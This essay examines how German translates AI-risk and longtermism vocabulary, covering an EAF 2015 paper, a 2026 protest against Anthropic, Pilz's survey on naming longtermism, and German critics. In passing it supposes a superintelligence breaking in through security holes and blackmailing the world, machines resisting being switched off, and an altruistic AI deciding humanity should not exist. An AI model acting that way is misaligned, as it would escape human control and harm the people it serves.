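The paper uses German terms for most of its ideas about AI risk. *KI-Sicherheit* is AI safety (KI is short for *künstliche Intelligenz*). *Intelligenzexplosion* (intelligence explosion) and *KI-Wettrüsten* (AI arms race) are compounds that readers can easily work out. *Existenzielles Risiko* (existential risk) is slightly harder, because in everyday German *existenzielle Sorgen* may simply be fears of losing one's livelihood. This could mislead readers, since the paper also predicts mass unemployment, but it helps that the paper refers to an existential risk "for humanity".

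Other terms stayed in English. The paper puts "Race to the Bottom" in quotation marks and explains that research might move to wherever standards are lowest. "Value-Loading-Problem", the difficulty of putting complex goals into a programming language without unintended results, is changed only by hyphenating it in the German style. The term came from specialist literature that the authors had read in English, and they cite even Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in the original.

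The 2015 paper has no noun for alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Instead it uses ordinary verbs: an AI is dangerous if its goals do not *übereinstimmen* (agree) with ours, and researchers must *einprogrammieren* (program in) ethical ones. Its answer to the charge of enslavement also mentions attempts to *richten* (direct) an AI's goal by human values. That verb is close to *Ausrichtung*, a German word for alignment, but the paper does not turn it into a term.

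The English version, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2015), has no such word either, so translation did not cause the gap. This summary otherwise follows the German one closely, but a few differences affect the meaning.

| Subject | German, November 2015 | English, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, by 2100 | *wahrscheinlich* (probable) | "plausible" |
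| Algorithms improving themselves to a superhuman level | to be expected | "may one day" happen |
| Dangers to self-driving cars | systemic failure | systemic failure and hacking |
| AI research that needs an ethics committee | brain-like systems that improve themselves | systems likely to suffer, "particularly" brain-like ones |

English readers therefore got a more cautious forecast and a broader proposal on suffering. EAF has since noted above the English text that it is out of date and may not represent the foundation's current views.

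German speakers later borrowed the missing noun, "alignment", from English. In December 2023 the German Science Media Center, which puts journalists in touch with researchers, held a press briefing with experts from German universities. The center's *AGI und Alignment* (2023) is in German but uses the English terms in its title, where AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence". The German word *Ausrichtung* can also mean the general direction of a company or the hosting of a tournament, so a newcomer may not notice that it is a technical term. "Alignment" is easier to recognize as one, but readers who don't know English can't tell what it means.

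Sharing human goals may not make an AI safe. In *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft*, Metzinger (2017) imagined a superintelligence that understands altruism, sympathises with people and concludes that human life contains more suffering than joy. It might then decide that humanity would be better off not existing. This machine is dangerous because it consistently pursues a goal it shares with many altruists, including EAF's founders.

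Translators had no trouble with "superintelligence" itself. acTVism's *Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten* (2025), a German version of an interview with an AI researcher, defines *Superintelligenz* as AI that is better than us at everything the mind can do, which is nearly the same as the 2015 paper's definition.

Control is less simple, since *Kontrolle* can mean power over something or just an inspection, as in *Passkontrolle*. The German publisher's description of Bostrom in *Superintelligenz* covers both meanings with *Kontroll- und Steuerungsprobleme* (problems of control and steering). *Kontrollverlust* (loss of control) is an everyday word that also applies to drinkers and people who lose their temper. Mannino and colleagues chose the verb *entgleiten* (to slip away), writing that control over AI technologies "and their use" might slip away from us. This wording covers people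 misusing AI as well as machines escaping control.

### What "sicher" means

*Sicherheit* can mean safety, security or certainty, and the paper uses it in all three senses. According to the paper, a dangerous arms race will come "with a probability bordering on *Sicherheit*" (certainty), and in the next sentence this race reduces the *Sicherheit* (safety) of AI research. The paper also describes a superintelligence that gets in through *Sicherheitslücken* (security holes) and blackmails the world.

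Context usually shows whether *Sicherheit* means safety or security, but in computing it tends to suggest security. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), calls itself the Federal Office for Information Security in English. Someone who knows the word from there may take *KI-Sicherheit* to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas EAF meant protecting everyone from AI. The ambiguity can also conveniently hide a change of emphasis. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but in German both names would be *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*.

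As Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, the US-based Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a protest against the company. The protesters' text, *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while it races to build self-improving AI. In November 2026, *Prominente Koalition* (Seyfferth 2026) reported on the protest on the German site Dr. Web, under a headline calling Anthropic "kein sicheres KI-Unternehmen".

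The translation is literal but loses one of the phrase's two meanings. In English, a "safe AI company" can be either an AI company that is safe or a company that makes safe AI. The German ending *-es* ties the adjective to *Unternehmen* (company), so only the first reading is possible. Just before a share sale, *sicher* also suggests a sound investment. Dr. Web's menu listed two stories about *Sicherheitslücken* (security flaws) in web software on the same day, so a reader might well have expected another story about security flaws. *Kein Unternehmen für sichere KI* would have been clearer.

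The protesters' other phrase, "AI safety company", translates worse into German, because a *Sicherheitsunternehmen* is normally a firm that supplies guards. Other journalists did not use the word. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* for the Swiss site watson, counted about 430 signatories and wrote that leading figures in AI were warning against Anthropic. Holly (2026), in *Anthropic*, an earlier article for the Berlin newspaper taz, compared the company's claims with its business and described it as posing as the industry's *Gewissen* (conscience), which captures the accusation better than any form of *sicher*.

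### Too much talk of danger?

Some German critics think warnings about AI distract people from the companies that build it. Joris Kanowski of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group in Berlin, wrote in October 2026 that people talk too much about the dangers of AI and too little about the danger of letting a few firms decide the future. Under the plans for Anthropic's share sale, its seven founders would keep control through a single special share, and four of them could make most decisions. Kanowski summarizes the founders' position as saying they must build the dangerous machine before others do. By that reasoning, the case for putting them in charge gets stronger as the danger sounds worse.

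Loi and colleagues add that risks from superintelligence cost companies nothing in the short run, since profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. They also suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracies so much that they could no longer deal with an existential threat, a route to disaster that longtermists seldom consider. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, doubted in an interview for Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025) that those who warn of superhuman AI know as much as the public assumes. She said people credit them with deep insight because they have access to things that nobody else can follow.

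This criticism applies only in part to the 2015 paper, which blames commercial incentives for the neglect of safety and calls for new legal duties for manufacturers. But the paper does not discuss who should own a superintelligence, and it describes control slipping away from "us" as if everyone had a share in it. It also argues against a ban because the work would only move somewhere worse, which is uncomfortably close to the reasoning Kanowski attributes to Anthropic's founders.

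People who take loss of control seriously can reply that changing the owner does not remove the problem. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), Heil interviewed the science fiction author Karl von Wendt about whether AI could escape control and become an existential risk. If the 2015 paper's argument is sound, a superintelligence in a public laboratory would have the same reasons to resist being switched off as one at Anthropic. Democratic ownership might slow the race and leave more time for research, but someone would still have to solve the technical problem.

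The two camps are mostly worried about different outcomes of the same race. Kanowski fears that Anthropic will succeed, leaving a few people with unprecedented wealth and power, while von Wendt writes about what happens if nobody can control the result. *The MisAnthropic Statement* warns of both outcomes, saying that self-improving AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". Its signatories include MIRI president Nate Soares and Peter Scholze, a mathematician who directs a Max Planck Institute in Germany.

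## The search for a German word for longtermism

German took its noun for alignment from English without anyone choosing it, but the translator Konstantin Pilz tried to choose a word for longtermism. In 2022 he found that searching the German web for the word turned up two articles in major newspapers and nothing by longtermism's supporters. Both articles portrayed the idea as far from reality and potentially dangerous. Pilz doubted that good German texts would guarantee kinder coverage, but he thought they would clear up misunderstandings and give journalists something to refer to.

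He spent about ten hours a week for three months on the project. He had introductory texts on longtermism translated, then articles on the main longtermist causes by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists. He then had some essays translated from *The Most Important Century*, a series about why this century may decide humanity's future, though he did not manage to proofread them all.

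Pilz thought that texts about effective altruism benefit from a translator who knows the ideas, but that professionals from outside the movement can usually convey them well. Scientific texts were harder, and Pilz had to rewrite most of an article on pandemics that could threaten civilisation because his translator had no background in biology. He advised against relying on volunteers, who needed more managing and produced weaker texts. Proofreading took the most time, and only people inside the movement could do it.

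More surprisingly, he concluded that introductions to effective altruism should be written in German from the start rather than translated. They could then use examples and framings that Germans already know, whereas translations easily read as foreign. He would have kept translation for scientific material. None of his texts had appeared when he wrote up the project. He called publishing them well extremely important, but publishing remained a weak point at EAD.

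### The proposals

Pilz expected that the first translation of "longtermism" would be hard to change later, so he asked other effective altruists for ideas and offered €50 for the best. Simon Grimm offered another €200 for anything especially promising. The thread, *Contest*, attracted dozens of suggestions, including *Tiefenfuturismus* (deep futurism), *Posterianismus* (from an old word for posterity) and *Giga-Generationen-Vertrag*, a joke on the "contract between generations" behind German state pensions. A contestant who knew very little German suggested *Langer Schlafstunde* for the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible, but a native speaker replied that it sounded like a long nap.

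Google Translate translated "longtermism" as *Langfristigkeit*, and one contestant's German grandmother also thought this was the best translation or close to it. But *Langfristigkeit* just means the property of being long-term, which a loan or a gas contract can have. It does not name the view that people should prioritize the distant future, and it provides no word for a person who holds that view.

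*Langzeitethik* (long-term ethics) at least sounds moral, but German compounds ending in *-ethik* usually name fields of study, such as *Medizinethik* (medical ethics). A medical ethicist can hold any opinion about euthanasia, and a *Langzeitethiker* could likewise conclude that the far future deserves no special attention.

*Longtermismus* solves both problems. It is recognisably the name of a doctrine, and *Longtermist* and *longtermistisch* are easy to form from it. One contestant pointed out that *-ismus* normally attaches to names or foreign stems, as in *Marxismus* and *Liberalismus*, which is why the more German *Langzeitismus* sounds so odd. But people who don't know English cannot work out what *Longtermismus* means, and the German noun *Term* doesn't help them because it means an expression in mathematics or logic.

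Moritz Hagemann proposed *Zukunftsschutz* (protection of the future), which is short and easy to understand. It sounds friendly because it resembles *Naturschutz* (nature conservation) and *Klimaschutz* (climate protection), and someone who practises it can be called a *Zukunftsschützer*. The main objection was to this same resemblance. One reader thought the word belonged on a placard at a climate demonstration and would put off the academic audience that the movement wanted. Another noted that it names an activity, whereas longtermism is a moral view. People can protect the future without considering it a key priority, and they can hold the view without acting on it.

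*Schutz* also implies that the future is worth protecting. FRI had argued for years that this depends on how much suffering the future contains. Its staff could easily call themselves longtermists, but *Zukunftsschützer* would have suited them badly.

Some contestants doubted that any single word would work. One suggested keeping the English term and explaining it with three German terms, one each for the claims that future people matter morally, that the future may be very large, and that people today can influence it. This is the most accurate of the proposals, but it would not work in a headline. Another contestant asked why everything always had to be translated. Pilz answered that the existing German texts on longtermism were very negative and made it look like a foreign idea, but he conceded that he might end up using the English word anyway.

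### An older German tradition

German philosophers had written about duties to distant generations under the name *Zukunftsethik* (ethics of the future) for decades before anyone coined "longtermism". The best-known work is Hans Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas thought that earlier ethics had dealt with people who lived near each other in space and time, and that modern technology had made this inadequate. He proposed a new imperative, modelled on Kant's, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth.

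Since nobody can predict those effects reliably, Jonas wanted pessimistic forecasts to carry more weight than optimistic ones when humanity's survival was at stake. EAF's 2015 paper reached a similar conclusion about AI by multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses. Jonas needed no such calculation, because he held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. He also distrusted promises of a perfect future, and his title is a reply to Ernst Bloch's utopian *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* ("The Principle of Hope").

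Dieter Birnbacher's *Verantwortung für zukünftige Generationen* ("Responsibility for Future Generations", 1988) is closer to effective altruism. Birnbacher is a utilitarian, so he counts the welfare of future people in the same way as that of people now. According to a contestant, he also argued for a large number of people and introduced the term *Langzeitverantwortung* (long-term responsibility).

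This contestant wanted translators to read the German literature before inventing a term, and suggested calling longtermists *Befürworter der Langzeitverantwortung* (advocates of long-term responsibility). Another, who had read Jonas at school and liked him, disagreed. Jonas requires that people in the future exist and live decently, while longtermists also want their lives to go as well as possible. Birnbacher's term, on the other hand, might convince readers that every longtermist is a utilitarian. The phrase was also impractical, because it has eleven syllables and German effective altruists were already saying *Longtermisten*.

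The second contestant was right about the differences but conceded that almost nobody would remember where the terms came from. If so, the differences are a poor reason to reject *Langzeitverantwortung*, which states a moral claim in ordinary German and is better than most of the entries. A stronger reason is that the phrase for its advocates is long. A German introduction to longtermism could still discuss Jonas, and Pilz later recommended that translators review the literature in their own language and connect to local ideas.

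### Thirty-two respondents

Pilz surveyed people about seven of the words and published the results on 27 June 2022 as *Germans' opinions on translations of "longtermism"* (Pilz 2022). He recruited 35 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each of them €2. Participants had to be in Germany but did not have to be German. They read a short explanation of longtermism and summarised it, and Pilz excluded three whose summaries were careless. The other 32 rated each word from 1 to 6, once as the name of the view and once as a label for "Clara", who wants much more money spent on preventing pandemics.

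| Name of the view | Rating | Word for Clara | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zukunftsschutz | 4.4 | Zukunftsschützerin | 4.6 |
| Longtermism | 4.0 | Longtermistin | 3.9 |
| Longtermismus | above 3.5 | Longtermistin | 3.9 |
| Langfristdenken | below 3.5 | Langzeitdenkerin | 3.8 |
| Langzeitismus | below 3.5 | Langzeitistin | 3.7 |
| Zukunftismus | above 3.5 | Zukunftistin | below 3.5 |
| Ganzzeitdenken | above 3.5 | Ganzzeitdenkerin | below 3.5 |

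*Langfristdenken* and *Langzeitdenken* both mean long-term thinking, and Pilz mixed them up. *Ganzzeitdenken* (whole-time thinking) was meant to convey that longtermists care about the entire future, not just the next century.

*Zukunftsschutz* won both times, and Hagemann got the €50. But its lead over "Longtermism" as a name was only 0.4 points, and Pilz did not test whether this could be due to chance. Because the same people rated both words, that test would require the difference between each person's two ratings, which cannot be worked out from the averages.

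Respondents also rated whether it would be better to adopt the English name instead of a German one. On a scale from 1 (clearly no) to 6 (clearly yes), with 3.5 as the neutral point, the average was 3.97 and the standard deviation 1.49. Pilz read this as a slight preference for English. The standard error is 1.49/√32, or about 0.26, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4 to 4.5. This includes 3.5, so the answers are compatible with a public that has no preference. The sample was probably also biased towards English, because people who take jobs on an American website are likely to read it well.

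The survey's wording favoured *Zukunftsschutz* because it described the view as a kind of *Schutz* (protection). Respondents judged each name in a sentence that defined it as the view that "der Schutz künftiger Generationen" (the protection of future generations) should have higher priority, and the explanation they had read beforehand also referred to protecting future generations. When a reader pointed this out, Pilz agreed to put less weight on the result and admitted that his own liking for *Zukunftsschutz* might have influenced the questions. No definition would have been quite neutral, though. One about humanity's *langfristige* (long-term) development would have favoured *Langfristdenken*.

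The summaries may be more informative than the ratings. Quite a few respondents took longtermism to be about saving the planet and cutting emissions, even before they saw the list of names. *Zukunftsschutz*, which echoes *Klimaschutz*, would have strengthened that impression. Pilz considered this an advantage for publicity, because climate change already had many Germans worried about future generations. The advantage would shrink once they learned that many longtermists rank climate change below AI.

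### Longtermism or Longtermismus

In the end, Pilz used the English word in his translations and recommended it for the movement's official German pages. *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel* had already introduced it, and he wanted people who looked it up to find more than a critical review in *Der Spiegel*. He still thought *Zukunftsschutz* could work in campaigns, such as those for better pandemic preparedness. He bought the web address zukunftsschutz.de and offered it to anyone who would fill it with content.

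German writers have since used both the English word and *Longtermismus*. In April 2023 the digital rights site netzpolitik.org published an interview headed "Longtermism" in its English version and *Longtermismus* in its German one. The site used *Longtermismus* again when announcing a critical talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hackers' conference, in December 2024. *Politik der dunklen Aufklärung* (Nosthoff and Maschewski 2025), published in the journal Mittelweg 36, uses the English noun with a German article, *des Longtermism*.

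So opponents have done much to make the word German, while Pilz, who wanted Germans to like the idea, left it in English. The *-ismus* ending suits the opponents because it groups *Longtermismus* with words like *Kapitalismus* and *Marxismus*, and netzpolitik.org calls longtermism an ideology. The name *Zukunftsschutz* would have been much harder to attack.

### What German critics object to

In the 2023 interview *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who was then a doctoral student in Hanover, told Menhard that longtermism makes present problems look trivial. Some longtermists estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future, most of them as computer simulations. If so, an action that helps 0.0001% of them helps 10⁵² people, and the 1.3 billion who live in poverty today hardly matter by comparison. From this point of view, climate change might kill tens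 of millions and still be a "little hiccup". According to heise online's *Missing Link*, effective altruists do not treat climate change as an existential threat, because it is unlikely to wipe out humanity.

*Philosophy Against the Present*, an English-language essay from the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, takes its example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The essay gives their assumptions as 10²⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, and a $1 billion fund that would cut this risk by a hundredth. By its calculation, each $100 would then save a trillion lives, far more than mosquito nets could. These figures actually give ten billion lives, and a trillion would require a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. This hundredfold error does not change the conclusion, which illustrates the critics' point that the advice depends almost entirely on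 the assumed number of future people.

The essay also objects to a 2013 claim by Nick Beckstead, who later agreed with EAF on the guidelines for writing about the future. Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. He added the condition "other things being equal", which the essay leaves out. Other things are far from equal, since saving a life costs much less in a poor country. But the claim reverses Singer's original reasoning that distance should not matter, and it understandably repels people who joined the movement to fight poverty.

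Torres also fears violence, because a person who believes that utopia is close and that someone stands in the way may conclude that killing even millions is justified. EAF's 2019 guidelines reflected a similar worry about pessimists. Torres traces the danger to a form of utilitarianism that treats people as "value containers", so that creating new happy people is as good as making existing people happier.

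*Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to an earlier essay by Torres, accuses Torres of confusing longtermism with one form of technological utopianism. Its author concedes that some early and well-known longtermists put too much emphasis on utopia. EAF's history supports this reply, since it worked on the far future for years without promising utopia, and many of its supporters would not have wanted to fill space with people. The reply is less effective against the complaint that longtermism neglects present problems, because EAF did give up most of its work on poverty and animals for the sake of a future that nobody can observe.

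Max Franz Johann Schnetker, the speaker at the Chaos Communication Congress, was more interested in what longtermism does for technology companies than in whether it is true. Max Weber had argued that Protestantism gave early capitalism its "spirit" by making hard work a religious duty. Schnetker argued that longtermism plays the same role in digital capitalism by turning the business goals of technology companies into a cosmic mission and driving its followers to achieve more. He also compared Elon Musk's and Peter Thiel's support for Donald Trump with the way earlier ideologies of individual achievement had drifted towards fascism.

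The comparison with Weber may explain why the idea is popular in Silicon Valley, but a convenient belief can still be true. Weber himself did not try to refute Calvinism. Schnetker also exaggerated in calling longtermism OpenAI's official company policy, because OpenAI has never adopted it as one.

Nosthoff and Maschewski are more careless about who counts as a longtermist. They name Musk, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen as supporters of both longtermism and the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement that wants to replace democracy with something like monarchy. Musk has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but Andreessen is a bad example because his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

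AlgorithmWatch takes a milder position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It agrees that people should consider long-term risks and use evidence to do good, but objects that longtermists and effective altruists overlook much of AI's social and political impact, and that they receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

### Generationengerechtigkeit

Most Germans who talk about duties to the future use the term *Generationengerechtigkeit* (justice between generations), which in politics often means pensions. The Stiftung für die Rechte zukünftiger Generationen (SRzG), a think tank founded in 1997 by five people aged 18 to 27, applies the term more broadly. SRzG's *Newsletter Okt 2025* (2025) announces eight articles judging the coalition agreement between the conservatives and the Social Democrats on pensions, climate policy and democratic reform,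 among other subjects. SRzG also performs plays outside parliaments to protest against parliamentarians' pension privileges, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026).

In September 2020 SRzG applied the idea to AI in *Generationengerechte Gestaltung von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Thomas Betten and Christina Wunder. The paper distinguishes justice between everyone alive and people not yet born from justice between today's old and young. It rejects the United Nations' 1987 standard, which requires only that future generations be able to meet their needs. Following the political philosopher Simon Caney, it demands that they be able to live at least as well as people do now.

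Much of the paper is about jobs, biased algorithms and the ownership of data, but its chapter on "strong AI" reads much like EAF's own work. Betten and Wunder cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, want no major AI research to take place in secret, and argue that urgent questions about present systems must not crowd out questions about more powerful ones. They recommend assuming no upper limit to what AI can do and preparing for the worst case now. They also fully endorse the Asilomar principles for AI from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that netzpolitik.org associates with Musk and longtermism. They make their case without counting future people or mentioning longtermism.

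The two ideas differ on how many people there should be. SRzG's standard concerns how well future generations live and does not require that there be many of them. Taken literally, it even permits extinction, because if no future generation exists, none lives worse than people do today. Jonas's imperative forbids extinction, and longtermism counts the lost lives as an enormous harm. A future full of miserable people would violate SRzG's standard. *Generationengerechtigkeit* would therefore have expressed EAF's fear of s-risks better than the fear of extinction, but "generations" normally means human ones, and EAF was also concerned about animals and machines.
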